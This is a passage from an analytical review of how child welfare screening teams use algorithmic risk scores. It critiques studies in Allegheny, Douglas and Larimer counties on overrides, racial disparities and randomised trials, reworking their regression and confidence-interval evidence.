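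The second referral alleged sexual abuse. The team had planned to screen it out because the child already had another open referral. When the team saw that the score was 20, one caseworker said she was uncomfortable and that somebody needed to talk to the family. The team then contacted the colleagues responsible for the open referral and proposed investigating both together. This was a good use of the score, because the original plan made sense only if those colleagues knew about the new allegation.

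Scores can influence staff in ways this count leaves out. In another meeting, staff worried that the score would lead a supervisor to reverse their decision to screen a family out. A team that expects a reversal may explain its decision more fully or recheck the file, even if it does not change its mind.

The article reports only that "a subset" of the 207 referrals had a visible score, so we cannot calculate exactly how rare the two changes were. If half of the referrals had one, the team changed its decision in about 2 percent of those cases. But a score that matches the team's decision gives the team no reason to change it. If only 20 scores clearly contradicted the team's decision, two changes would be one in ten, a more respectable record for a tool meant to catch occasional mistakes.

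### What the regression can show

The researchers also tested whether higher scores were associated with more investigations. In a logistic regression, the coefficient was −0.02 per point of score on the log-odds scale, with a standard error of 0.04 and a p-value of 0.72. The p-value means that, if there were no association, chance would produce one at least this large 72 percent of the time. (The rounded coefficient and standard error give a p-value of about 0.62, but rounding can explain the difference.) The researchers took this as confirmation that scores did not lead staff to reconsider, except in isolated cases.

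The estimate is too imprecise to confirm that. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.06 per point. Over the 19 points between the lowest and highest scores, even the upper end makes a large difference:

e^(19 × 0.058) ≈ 3

The data are therefore compatible with families that score 20 having three times the odds of investigation of families that score 1. In that case, if teams investigated 40 percent of the lowest-scoring families, they would investigate 67 percent of the highest-scoring ones. At the other end of the interval, the highest-scoring families would have less than a sixth of the odds of the lowest-scoring ones.

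The standard error also allows a rough guess at the missing number of referrals. In a regression with one predictor and a weak association, it is approximately

standard error ≈ 1 / √(N × p(1 − p) × v)

where *N* is the number of referrals, *p* is the share that teams investigated and *v* is the variance of the scores. If teams investigated 60 percent and the scores were evenly spread, *v* would be about 33 and *N* about 80. Douglas County has more low scores than high ones, which would reduce *v* and could raise *N* to 100 or so. This assumes that the regression used only referrals with a visible score and had no other variables. It suggests that the researchers were looking for a pattern in a fairly small sample.

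A larger sample would make the estimate more precise, but it would leave a more basic problem. Like adherence, an association between scores and decisions can exist even if nobody looks at the score. Teams may investigate high-scoring families more often because they have read the same history, or less often because the agency is already working with many of them. To separate these patterns from the effect of the score, one needs referrals for which the county calculated a score but did not show it to the team. The full comparison would be

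log-odds of investigation = a + b × score + c × seen + d × (score × seen)

where "seen" is 1 if the team could see the score and 0 if it could not. The association that would exist anyway is *b*, and *d* is the amount by which seeing the score changes it. A regression on referrals with a visible score can estimate only the sum, *b* + *d*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *b* is −0.06 and *d* is 0.04. The sum is −0.02, exactly the coefficient in the article, even though seeing the score has made teams noticeably more likely to investigate high-scoring families relative to low-scoring ones.

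Before Douglas County had the tool, its screen-in rate was 46 percent at the bottom of the scale and just under 60 percent at the top. That implies a rise of at most 0.03 per point, which is well inside the regression's confidence interval. The regression therefore cannot distinguish between a team that carried on as before and one whose decisions the score modestly influenced in either direction.

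The transcripts are much better evidence than the regression. They contain only two visible changes of mind, and one caseworker said that a surprising score mostly did not change what she thought. But the transcripts may not show a change that nobody voices, such as when a caseworker expects a high score and argues more cautiously before it appears. The trial that produced the recordings has the comparison group needed to look for such effects.

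### Why the teams did not resist

Wildeman and his co-authors looked for signs that staff resisted the tool, as police officers and court staff have sometimes resisted similar ones, and found none. Nobody in the transcripts refused on principle to use a score or described the tool as a threat to their professional authority. The teams opened it when the procedure required it, and complained about particular scores.

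This seems to conflict with the interviews in Allegheny County, where staff felt watched and sometimes followed the score against their own judgment. The difference may be that the Douglas County score placed fewer demands on caseworkers. The team saw it after reaching a decision, it set no default, and it rarely forced anyone to reconsider. Caseworkers have little reason to campaign against a score they can easily dismiss. The researchers suggest two other reasons: the tool was new, and caseworkers tend to have short careers and a weak position compared with judges.

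Staff also knew that researchers would study the recordings, and one caseworker told another that this was "why they're watching us". The researchers doubt that people censored themselves much, because staff chatted freely about their personal interests and did not know the study's research questions. This is some evidence that the meetings were natural, but it is weaker evidence about resistance, since a caseworker can chat freely on camera and still keep quiet about a tool that her managers have just introduced. The cameras may also have made teams more careful to open the score at the proper time.

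The researchers could not follow individual caseworkers across meetings, so they could not tell whether anyone became more or less sceptical of the score with experience. The county has since updated the tool, and its teams moved to virtual meetings during the pandemic. The county's screen-in rate fell by 8 to 10 percent between 2020 and 2025, as the agency tried to reduce the over-reporting of families of colour. The caseworkers in the recordings were reacting to an early version of the score, and few of them had seen enough families return to the agency to know how often the score had been right.

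## Overrides in agency records

Agency records cover tens of thousands of referrals, while interviews and recordings cover a few hundred at most. The records usually include the score, the screening decision and any later removal from home. But they seldom show whether an override was right, because the screening decision affects both what happens to the family and what the agency learns about it.

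### Why overrides are hard to judge

When staff screen a family in, an investigator visits the home and records what she finds. If they screen the family out, nobody visits and the agency learns nothing more unless someone calls again, so its records don't show whether a child who is never reported again is safe or in danger.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff have 200 high-scoring families and choose 100 at random to investigate. In each group, 20 families have a child in enough danger that a court would order removal. Investigators find 18 of the 20 in their group, while later calls reveal only six in the other. The records will show removals in 18 percent of the investigated families and 6 percent of the rest. A manager could easily conclude that staff had correctly identified the safer families, even though they chose at random.

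An investigation that ends without a removal is also hard to interpret, because the visit may have been unnecessary or the investigator may have arranged help that kept the child at home. The researcher's choice of outcome matters too, since screeners are often more concerned with immediate safety than with whether the child is removed within two years.

Researchers have tried to avoid these problems by using a computer fault, a hypothetical agency that always follows the score, the date a county introduced its tool, and the time of day teams met.

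### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

After Allegheny County launched its tool in August 2016, many of the scores screeners saw were wrong. Some database queries returned zeros instead of the real counts, so a family with a long history could look as if it had a short one. The county eventually found the fault and, unusually, made it public. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores staff had seen with the scores the model should have produced, using 11,802 referrals on which staff had a real choice.

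The fault allows a test of both the tool and the staff because their errors can be checked against a corrected score, which is normally missing. Screeners could have caught the mistakes, since they could still read the family's true history in the county's data system. Researchers could not ethically have shown staff wrong scores on purpose. The corrected score is still only a forecast, so a decision that agrees with it may still be wrong about the child.

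The first version of the tool put a "mandatory" flag on referrals with a removal score of 18 or more, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to screen these out. If staff had simply followed what the tool displayed, they would have screened in referrals with correct and faulty scores at the same rate.

| What staff saw | Was it correct? | Share screened in |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 | Correct, or too high | About 30% |
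| Score of 11 to 15 | Too low | Almost 60% |
| Mandatory flag | All flagged referrals | 66% |
| Mandatory flag | Flagged by mistake | 57% |

Staff made some use of the tool. After its launch, they screened in 71 percent of the referrals that should have been flagged, up from 58 percent, while the overall screen-in rate stayed at around 45 percent. But their decisions matched the corrected scores better than the scores they were shown. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that staff could identify cases where the tool was wrong.

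That slightly overstates the results. They show that staff did not follow the score blindly, but not that staff noticed anything wrong with it, though the families benefited equally either way. A screener who never looked at the score would have produced much the same pattern in the top half of the table, because families with underestimated scores had worse histories, which she could read herself.

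Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova returned to the question in a longer paper, also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They compared referrals with the same corrected score, controlling for the month, the screener and the type of allegation. The odds that staff would screen a family in were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was correct. Among families that staff screened in, the odds that the agency would offer services or reopen an old case were about 2.8 times as high when the displayed score was too low.

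These families were therefore riskier than even their corrected scores implied. The researchers could partly predict the size of the error from other facts about the case, and staff may have been responding to those facts. The services measure also covers only investigated families, so it cannot show how many families staff missed whose risk the score underestimated.

The evidence about false alarms is weaker, because only 41 referrals were given a mandatory flag by mistake. Compared with similar referrals without a flag, their odds of being screened in were about 2.4 times as high, but their odds of leading to services or a reopened case were less than a third as high. This looks like automation bias, although with so few referrals it could be chance. It is compatible with the figures in the table, since a false flag seems to have made staff more likely to investigate, but by less than a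 true one did.

The fault was also more widespread than later descriptions suggest. Rittenhouse and colleagues write that it affected a small fraction of referrals. By Fogliato and colleagues' counts, the displayed score exactly matched the corrected one in only 22 percent of 10,946 referrals. It was too low in 53 percent and too high in 24 percent. Most of the differences were small, and some had other causes, such as a change in who the alleged perpetrator was. But of the 2,849 referrals that should have had a mandatory flag, 1,958 did not display one. Staff screened in those referrals about as often as the ones that displayed the flag.

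It probably helped that many screeners had learned the job before the tool existed and were used to working from the raw records. Newer staff may not have this habit. It probably also helped that the tool displayed no reasons for its scores. If it had listed "previous referrals: 0" for a family with six, someone might have caught the fault within days, but screeners might instead have trusted the list and stopped opening the file.

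### Racial gaps with and without staff

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared Allegheny staff's decisions with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child the tool rated high-risk. They found that the score alone would have produced a much larger gap between Black and white children.

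On April 19, 2022, shortly before the researchers were due to present the paper at a conference, county employees told them they had used the wrong files to decide which referrals counted. The employees also said the variable identifying each child contained errors, and recommended a different way to exclude families with active cases. The county sent new data on April 27. Two days later, the researchers published a complete rerun of the analysis, *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The number of children fell from 51,750 to 35,697, but the main result hardly changed.

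| Share of children screened in | Black | White | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone, original data | 71.0% | 51.0% | 20.0 |
| Staff using the score, original data | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9.0 |
| Score alone, county's data | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff using the score, county's data | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom built the tool, make a different objection, that the comparison is purely theoretical because the county never meant the tool to work without people. This is true, but anyone who wants to know what staff discretion contributes has to imagine the decisions without it.

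A more serious weakness is that the two policies lead to investigations of different numbers of children. In the county's data, the score alone would have screened in about 59 percent of these Black and white children, while staff screened in about 47 percent. Fogliato and colleagues removed this difference by considering a hypothetical tool that screens in the same number of referrals as staff did, starting with the highest scores. It would have screened in 66 percent of referrals involving Black children and 51 percent of the others, a gap of 15 points. The gap under staff was 9 points, which is still smaller, but by about 6 points rather than 11.

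It does not follow that staff were correcting a racial bias in the score. Black children in Allegheny have higher scores on average, so any decision-maker who follows the score loosely will have a smaller racial gap than the score does. Imagine staff who pay no attention to race and screen in 60 percent of high-risk children and 40 percent of the rest. With the county's figures for how many children were high-risk, the gap would be

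(0.60 − 0.40) × (67.9 − 50.0) ≈ 3.6 points

Staff who tossed a coin for every family would have no gap, so a small gap does not by itself show good judgment. The real gap of 7.1 points is larger than the one in this example. This is consistent with Fogliato and colleagues' finding that staff were more likely to screen in Black children than other children with the same score, both before and after the launch. Staff narrowed the gap by departing from the score in general, but they still treated Black families more severely than other families with the same score.

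The interviews give some idea of why workers departed from the score. In GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the study, one of the researchers describes a worker who checked a family's criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs. The worker saw no connection between a prison term ten years ago and what was happening in the family now. If Black parents are more likely to have an old conviction, ignoring old convictions will narrow the racial gap, whether or not the worker is thinking about race. The blog post leaves open whether workers intended this effect.

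To judge whether the worker was right about the conviction, one would need to know how families with old convictions fared. An old conviction may be irrelevant to a call about truancy, but if such records predicted removal in the model's training data, ignoring all of them would discard some useful information.

The researchers also tried to measure accuracy, but the result depended on which data they used. In the original data, the score alone was accurate for 51.0 percent of children and staff for 46.5 percent. In the county's data, the score was accurate for 48.4 percent and staff for 50.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data can show which was more accurate. They also point out that staff were aiming at different outcomes from those the tool predicts, so measuring staff against the tool's targets is like judging "a player's performance at a game they are not actually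 playing".

### The gap before and after the tool

For an agency deciding whether to adopt a score, the more useful comparison is between staff who have one and staff who don't. Rittenhouse and colleagues, whose study appeared in its published form in July 2026, compared 79,725 Allegheny referrals from before and after August 2016. All were referrals that staff could choose to screen out, and none came after September 2019. In simplified form, the regression is

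screened in = β₀ Black + β₁ After + β₂ (Black × After) + controls

where "Black" is 1 if the referral includes at least one Black child and "After" is 1 if it came after the launch. The racial gap before the tool is β₀, and β₂ is how much the gap changed. The controls include the allegation, the type of caller and the children's ages. For β₂ to measure the effect of the tool, the gap must otherwise have stayed the same.

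Before the launch, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to screen in a referral that involved a Black child. After the launch, this gap fell by 3.3 points. Among referrals with similar characteristics and the same score, it fell by 3.1 points from 6.4. It fell most among referrals scoring 18 to 20, by 6.0 points from 9.2. In Grimon and Mills' randomised trial, by contrast, access to a score narrowed the gap mainly among low-scoring children.

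A gap may be justified if the children in one group are in more danger, so the researchers also estimated the gap between Black and white children with the same potential for future maltreatment, which they defined as entering foster care within six months if left at home. Nobody can observe this for children whom staff screened in, so they could only calculate a range for the gap. The estimated gap fell from roughly 9 to 10 points before the tool to 6 to 7 points afterwards.

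The gap in removals within three months also narrowed by 1.9 points, from 3.7 to 1.8. To check whether this was part of a wider trend, the researchers used abuse referrals as a control group, because the county must by law investigate all of them, whatever the score. With this comparison, the estimated narrowing was 1.7 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from slightly below zero to about 3.5 points. Investigators and judges did not see the score, so any effect on removals must have come through the choice of which families to investigate.

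Decisions seem to have improved for both white and Black children. The rate at which staff screened out a child who then entered foster care within six months fell by 22 percent for white children and 11 percent for Black children. Investigations that did not substantiate any allegation fell by 18 percent for both groups. Among the highest-scoring referrals, however, more investigations ended without a removal, which is worse if those families got no help.

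These findings rely on comparing one period with another, and the tool may not have been the only change between them. The researchers know of no other change in screening that coincided with the launch. A 2014 change in state law had widened the definition of child abuse and the list of mandated reporters, but the researchers do not expect it to have affected the screening of Black and white families differently. Two of the three authors also have a stake in the result. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan disclose that they still work with the county on other projects and have interests in a data analytics company.

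### Did the gap change or not?

De-Arteaga and colleagues looked at the same county and found no significant change in racial disparities, either in their original study or in a follow-up. The raw gaps in the three sets of figures differ less than the conclusions suggest.

| Figures from | Years and unit | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | 2015–2017, referrals | 9 points | 9 points |
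| Stapleton and colleagues, county's data | 2015 to mid-2018, children | 7.8 points | 7.1 points |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | 2010–2019, referrals | 10.9 points | 7.6 points |

The studies disagree more about the years before the tool than about the years after it. Rittenhouse and colleagues average over a much longer earlier period, and they note that the gap was unusually small in the last quarter before the launch. A study that starts in 2015 would therefore measure a smaller fall. This cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Rittenhouse and colleagues' yearly estimates show that the gap fell even between 2015 and 2016. The gap then grew back part of the way, except among the highest-scoring referrals.

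The earlier studies were also too small to rule out a change of this size. In the main racial comparison by Fogliato and colleagues, the change in the gap after the launch, for a correctly scored referral without a flag, is

−0.035 − 0.007 × score

on the log-odds scale. At a score of 12 this is about −0.12, which near a screen-in rate of 50 percent means a gap roughly 3 points smaller. That is almost exactly what the larger study found. The uncertainty around these two numbers was so wide that the researchers could not distinguish the change from zero, and they reported that the tool had not affected disparities. It would have been more accurate to say that they could not tell.

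So the studies are compatible, and the best reading is that the gap narrowed modestly. The cause is less clear. Rittenhouse and colleagues attribute much of the narrowing to the default that sends high-scoring families to an investigation. Yet in the first 17 months, about two-thirds of the referrals that should have displayed the mandatory flag did not. If the gap among high-scoring referrals was already falling then, the default is unlikely to explain all of the narrowing. Staff may have been responding to the score itself, or reading family histories more carefully because they knew the tool would use them.

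The county also commissioned an evaluation from Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince at Stanford, who published their first results in 2019. They used an interrupted time series, which tests whether outcomes after the launch depart from the earlier trend. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, the evaluation suggested that screen-in decisions had become more accurate, particularly for referrals involving white children, but it had limited power to detect effects. The follow-up lasted only 17 months, and many of the scores were wrong in the first 17 months after the launch, so the evaluation is probably weak evidence of how the tool performs when it works properly.

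### Morning and afternoon teams

A different comparison comes from a western county that introduced a score in December 2021. Teams that met in the morning could see the score, but a technical limit in the county's computer system hid it from teams that met in the afternoon. Haim and Vaithianathan studied 129,479 records from October 2020 to September 2023, each for one child on one referral. Vaithianathan helped develop the tool.

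Their method, difference-in-differences, asks whether morning decisions changed more than afternoon decisions once the score arrived:

Y = β₀ + β₁ Morning + β₂ After + β₃ (Morning × After) + controls

Here Y is the decision, "Morning" is 1 for a morning team and "After" is 1 once the county had the tool. The controls cover the family, the allegation, the caller, the supervisor and the day. The effect of making the score available is

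β₃ = (morning after − morning before) − (afternoon after − afternoon before)

This is the effect of being able to see the score, whether or not the team looked. Subtracting the afternoon change removes anything that affected both kinds of team, such as a new policy or the end of a school year.

The county's timestamps were unreliable, so the researchers could not tell morning teams from afternoon teams before the launch. After it, morning teams screened in 48 percent of children and afternoon teams 37 percent. The gap before the launch is unknown. If it was 14 points, the score reduced screen-ins by 3 points, and if it was 8, the score increased them by 3. The researchers present a difference-in-differences equation as their main design but later concede that the timestamps made it impossible to estimate. Controlling for the supervisor and the day helps somewhat, but it cannot replace the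 missing comparison. Afternoon teams also saw more very high-risk families.

The screening estimates use far fewer than 130,000 records. One set, based on 22,792 records, tests whether having the score available changed screening decisions. With all the controls, teams were about 4 percentage points less likely to screen in low-risk children when the score was available, but the true difference could easily be zero. The other set, based on 6,845 records, compares teams that used the score with teams that didn't. With the same controls, teams that used it were about 9 percentage points less likely to screen in low-risk children.

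The paper is inconsistent about the direction of this effect. The abstract reports that access to the score reduced screen-ins of low-risk referrals, but a passage in the results attributes the overall effect to increased screen-ins of low-risk and very low-risk referrals. The regressions support the abstract, so the passage is probably an error. The abstract also limits the effect to lower-risk referrals, but the estimates for the score's availability show screen-ins of high-risk children rising by nearly 5 points. One table shows fewer new referrals of the same families within two years when teams used the score, and another shows more.

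The score's display may have influenced decisions separately from the score itself. Each score came with a risk category and a colour, from green to red. Children just over the line from "high" to "very high", where the colour changed from orange to red, were more likely to get a formal investigation than children just below it. The county had never told teams what red should mean. But most other category changes made no difference, and crossing from "very low" to "low" seemed to reduce screen-ins, which makes little sense and suggests that some of these jumps are due to chance.

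Haim and Vaithianathan report that the effects were strongest in the first months and then faded, although none of their tables tracks this. Yet teams opened the tool more often over time. They may have learned to anticipate the score, or they may have opened the tool without taking much notice of it. The researchers argue that agencies can either leave the score optional and lose its effect, or enforce it and reduce discretion. They lean towards a default, partly because the score predicted removals better than the teams' decisions did. But the teams were judging a new allegation, which the score leaves out, rather than trying to predict removals.

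### When overrides correct errors and when they add them

The evidence is better for overriding a low score than a high one, partly because screening in a low-scoring family leads to an investigation, through which the agency learns whether the family needed help. In Allegheny, more than half of the investigated families whose displayed scores were mistakenly low, at 11 to 15, went on to receive services, compared with 15 percent of other families with scores in that range. Staff had information that the faulty scores lacked, and they used it well.

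When staff screen out a high-scoring family, they usually learn nothing from it. The false flags suggest that staff sometimes investigated when they should have overridden the score. Fewer high-scoring children entered foster care after being screened out, which suggests that staff had also been screening out some families they should have investigated. Part of that decline is automatic, since staff who screen out fewer high-scoring families will miss fewer children even if they choose no better. But the decline still means that some of the families they used to screen out had been scored correctly.

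Overrides probably add errors when they come from the screener's habits and not from the case. Rittenhouse and colleagues calculated the racial gap for each of 29 screeners who had worked both before and after the launch. Several had very large gaps before the launch, but the screeners were much more alike afterwards. The county did not assign referrals at random, so differences between families may explain some of the earlier variation, but they are unlikely to explain all of it. Screeners with unusually large gaps were probably not seeing facts that their colleagues missed.

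A better test would compare similar families whom staff treated differently for reasons unrelated to the family. Rittenhouse and colleagues are now studying children who score near the threshold where Allegheny's default begins. A child just above the threshold is more likely to be investigated than one just below it, but the two may otherwise be similar. Fogliato and colleagues doubt that this works for the Allegheny tool, because its inputs change in steps and families on either side of a threshold may differ in important ways. An agency could avoid that objection by having a second worker review a random sample of the high-scoring families that staff want to screen out. The second worker would not know the score or the first decision, and would review each file before it closes.

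## Randomised trials of showing staff a score

Three American counties have decided at random when their staff could see a risk score. In Larimer and Northampton, children did better on at least one measure when staff had the score. The third trial, in Douglas County, was disrupted by the pandemic and was too small to show whether children benefited. Random assignment avoids the main problem with agency records, because the families whose scores staff can see differ from the rest only by chance. But staff made the final decision with or without a score, so the trials measure the effect of showing the score, not the effect of staff discretion.

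### Teams, households and repeat referrals

Vaithianathan and colleagues describe how an administrator in Douglas County used an online randomiser each morning to choose which screening teams would see scores that day. Christopher Wildeman and Maria Fitzpatrick, then at Cornell University, evaluated the tool independently. In Larimer County, Grimon and Mills randomised whole households. Each household was assigned at its first referral during the trial and was meant to keep that assignment for every later referral.

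The difference matters because many families are referred more than once. Children in the Larimer trial averaged 2.2 referrals while it ran. If half of Douglas County's teams had scores on any given morning, a family whose first referral went to a team without scores would have an even chance of getting a team with scores the next time, and after three more referrals only one such family in eight would still have had no score. The two groups grow more alike with each referral, so the Douglas design mainly measures the effect of showing a score once. The Larimer design measures the effect of showing the score every time a family is referred, which is closer to what happens when a county adopts a tool.

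Assigning teams rather than families also keeps families with and without scores from competing for attention in the same meeting. A Larimer team discussed both in one meeting, and could have given more attention to families with scores at the expense of the others. Grimon and Mills found no sign of this, though their estimates are imprecise. Neither design stops staff from learning from the scores. About 40 people rotated through the Douglas teams, so a caseworker could see scores one day and apply what she had learned to families without scores the next. If what she had learned was useful, the trial would understate the value of the score.

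Assigning groups instead of individual children also costs precision. A common approximation is

effective sample = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

where *n* is the number of children, *m* is the number in each group and *r* is the correlation between their outcomes. In their power calculations, Grimon and Mills assumed an average of two children per household and a correlation of 0.4. On those figures, their 4,681 children carry about as much information as 3,340 unrelated ones. In Douglas County the group was everyone a team discussed that morning, so *m* was larger, although families who share only a meeting have less in common than siblings do.

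Until March 2021, an error overwrote some families' assignments in the Larimer lottery, and Grimon and Mills dropped 238 children because of it. The attempted repair then assigned siblings with no listed mother one at a time, and put them all in the group with scores if any one of them drew it. Three such siblings therefore had a 1 in 8 chance of being in the group without scores, instead of 1 in 2. The analysis adjusts for this. The repair also moved 80 children from the group without scores to the group with them. If these 80 are assumed to have had no harmful hospital visits, the main result shrinks by about a fifth and its p-value rises from 0.046 to 0.101.

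### A small effect in Douglas County

Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman published the Douglas County results in *Algorithms and Decision-Making* (2025). In a later summary, Wildeman and his co-authors reported that teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk referrals and no less likely to screen out low-risk ones. They suggest that staff worried more about missing a child in danger than about making an unnecessary visit. The small effect is consistent with the recorded meetings, in which only two decisions visibly changed.

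Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) estimates that the score saved about 5 percent of the time per referral, or about 36 seconds in meetings where teams spent 12 minutes on each family. This is slightly odd, because teams had already read the family's history before they opened the score. Perhaps discussions ended sooner when the score matched the team's view. Larimer teams also took about 5 percent less time with the score, or one minute out of 20, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

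The Allegheny County Department of Human Services says that Douglas staff relied less on the score when they had better information from other sources. This is how discretion should work, but it also limits how large an effect a trial can detect.

COVID disrupted the trial, and it had too little statistical power to detect changes in children's later outcomes. Detecting changes in rare outcomes requires very large samples. Even the Larimer trial had only about a 20 percent chance of detecting a 15 percent change in removals from home. An agency can therefore learn almost nothing from a finding of "no significant effect" on removals in either county.

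### Hospital admissions in Larimer County

The Larimer trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022. About a third of the children with scores are missing from the analysis, for example because a sibling was already in the trial or the referral never went to a regular team. The trial's plan in the AEA RCT Registry (2020), a public register of trials, required teams to check the score whenever it was available, but in practice checking was voluntary.

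Grimon and Mills include every child whose team had access to the score, whether or not the team looked at it, so they measure the effect of offering the score. If the whole effect came from the 73 percent of cases in which teams recorded the score, the effect of looking at it would be about 1.4 times as large (1/0.73).

They measured results using hospital records from across the state, because a child protection agency has much less influence over these than over its own records of removals and repeat referrals. They counted six kinds of visit that researchers have linked to abuse or neglect, and excluded the first 30 days after each child's referral, when an investigation might itself lead to a doctor's visit.

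| Hospital visits per child | Average without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 0.543 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Substance use or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.59 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.14 |

All six fell, which is encouraging, but none of the changes is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The 95 percent confidence interval for injuries runs from a fall of about 43 percent to a rise of about 2 percent. In the January 2025 version of the paper, Grimon and Mills estimated the fall in injuries at 29 percent. The trial had ended by then, so the change to 21 percent must come from corrections or different choices in the analysis. An agency should treat both numbers as rough estimates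 when planning.

The main result combines the six outcomes into a harm index. For each kind of visit, the researchers subtracted the average in the group without scores and divided by that group's standard deviation:

*z* = (child's visits − average visits) / standard deviation

The index was the average of a child's six *z* values, rescaled so that the group without scores had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Access to the score lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). For comparison, the index was 0.46 higher for children who went into foster care during the trial than for those who did not.

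The index gives each category equal weight, so a rare visit counts for far more than a common one. Judging by the standard errors, one visit with a maltreatment code raises the index roughly ten times as much as one emergency visit. This is defensible, because most children who go to an emergency room have not been abused, but it also lets a few children change the average a lot.

They probably did. The share of children in the worst 1 percent of the index fell from 1.5 percent without the score to about 0.6 percent with it. Only about 47 children are in this group, some 31 of them from families without scores. Their values ranged from 2.6 to 29. If they averaged 6, which is an assumption, the difference in their numbers would account for the entire effect:

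0.0088 × 6 ≈ 0.053

A screening tool should have an effect on a few badly harmed children, and Grimon and Mills regard this result as a sign that the score reduced maltreatment. But they did not plan this comparison in advance, and a result that depends on so few children could be quite different in a second trial. Their cost estimate depends on the same children. They assume about 20 fewer maltreated children at a public cost of $62,500 each. That would save $1.25 million, compared with about $280,000 to build the tool and run it for two years.

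The plan partly protects against the researchers having picked favourable outcomes. According to the AEA RCT Registry, they listed their hospital measures in detail in September 2022, after the trial ended but before they received the records. They had not said how they would combine the measures into an index. Several other ways of building the index give similar results, although a count of harmful visits, with each visit counted once, fell by 13 percent with a p-value of 0.10.

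### The same number of investigations for different families

Giving teams access to the score did not change the overall number of investigations or lead them to investigate high-scoring children more often. An earlier draft reported that teams with access investigated these children slightly less often, but that result disappeared when Grimon and Mills removed 544 children whose referrals had gone to an overflow group that never opened the tool.

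If the score helped children without increasing investigations, teams must have chosen different families or treated them differently. The researchers first looked at the children whom teams screened out. No investigator visited these families, so a difference in later harm should reflect which families the teams had screened out. The children's harm index was 0.06 lower when the team had the score (p-value about 0.07). The test is imperfect because some of these children were referred again, and the team then had the score again.

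The investigations provide somewhat stronger evidence. Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children whom teams had screened in with the score, compared with 6 percent of those screened in without it. The investigators could not see the score, so it probably did not make them search harder.

These numbers make a demanding claim about investigations. Teams screened out about 70 percent of children. If those children would have suffered 0.06 less harm on average, the 30 percent whom teams screened in must have been at greater risk by

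0.06 × 0.7 / 0.3 = 0.14

Yet harm fell overall, so the explanation can be right only if investigations prevented all of that extra harm and slightly more. That is possible if the visits led to real help, but the trial did not measure what the investigators did for each family.

Another test by Grimon and Mills adds almost nothing to the case that better choices caused the improvement. They drew a thousand random groups of children and found that each extra one-point fall in harm among screened-out children went with an extra fall of 0.72 points overall. But screened-out children made up 70 percent of the sample, so chance variation in their outcomes would by itself produce a figure of about 0.70.

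According to the researchers, a score based on old records helped teams choose better because it saved staff the work of piecing together a family's history and freed their attention for the current allegation. For example, a score of 18 might prompt someone to ask what had changed since the last investigation, and the team could then decide that nothing had changed.

The teams' notes give this account modest support. With the score, the share of notes that mentioned siblings or custody rose from 59 to 63 percent, and the share with words about time rose from 65 to 69 percent. But the time words include "prior", "past" and "history" as well as "new" and "current", so the second increase could mean that teams were reading the current allegation more carefully, or just that they were talking more about the past.

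The reduction in harm came almost entirely from complicated referrals, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the team talked for at least 15 minutes. A score that saved effort would matter most in these cases. The score might also have worked as a reminder to think about history, whatever the number was, and Grimon and Mills acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

The original design could have helped to separate these possibilities. According to the AEA RCT Registry, the researchers planned four groups: no tool, a score, an explanation of the family's risk factors without a score, and both together. The agency asked the researchers to drop the explanations because providing them was not feasible. If the explanation alone had worked as well as the score, the number would have mattered little. The trial would also have shown whether explanations helped staff decide when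 to disregard a score.

### Could the algorithm have done better alone?

The algorithm alone did not decide cases for any group of families in Larimer County, because state law requires some investigations and rules out others whatever the score. Grimon and Mills therefore had to estimate what would have happened if it had. They took the children whose teams had no score, ranked them by risk and assumed that the algorithm would have selected the top 30 percent for investigation, the same share that the teams investigated. They then estimated each child's outcome under those decisions.

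| | Algorithm would investigate | Algorithm would screen out |
|---|---|---|
| Team investigated | Use the child's actual harm | Use the actual harm, as if the investigation had made no difference |
| Team screened out | Subtract an assumed benefit, *R*, from the actual harm | Use the child's actual harm |

The top right cell gives a best case for the algorithm, because it can cancel a team's investigation without harming the child. Teams with the score did slightly better than this best case when *R* was below one standard deviation, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The paper's abstract states that people and algorithm together "would outperform" automation, but the estimate for harm to children is equally compatible with a tie.

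In the table, both methods investigate 30 percent of children, so the algorithm adds one investigation for each one it cancels. If every investigation prevented the same amount of harm, the algorithm would do exactly as well as teams without a score. It can do better only if the children it adds benefit more from an investigation than the children it drops. Nobody observed how the added children would have fared with an investigation, or the dropped children without one.

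Grimon and Mills also considered a less drastic rule, which would leave most decisions to staff but require an investigation when the score was above some threshold. Among children with a score of 20 whom teams screened out, the harm index was nearly 0.6 above average when the team could not see the score, but only 0.1 above average when it could. Staff who saw the score already seemed to be finding most of the endangered children, so the researchers expect a mandate would bring little benefit for the extra investigations it required.

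This reading is reasonable for Larimer, but it depends on a small group. The five highest scores together covered 1,320 children, so each half of the trial probably had about 100 screened-out children with a score of 20. The difference between the halves has a p-value of 0.07.

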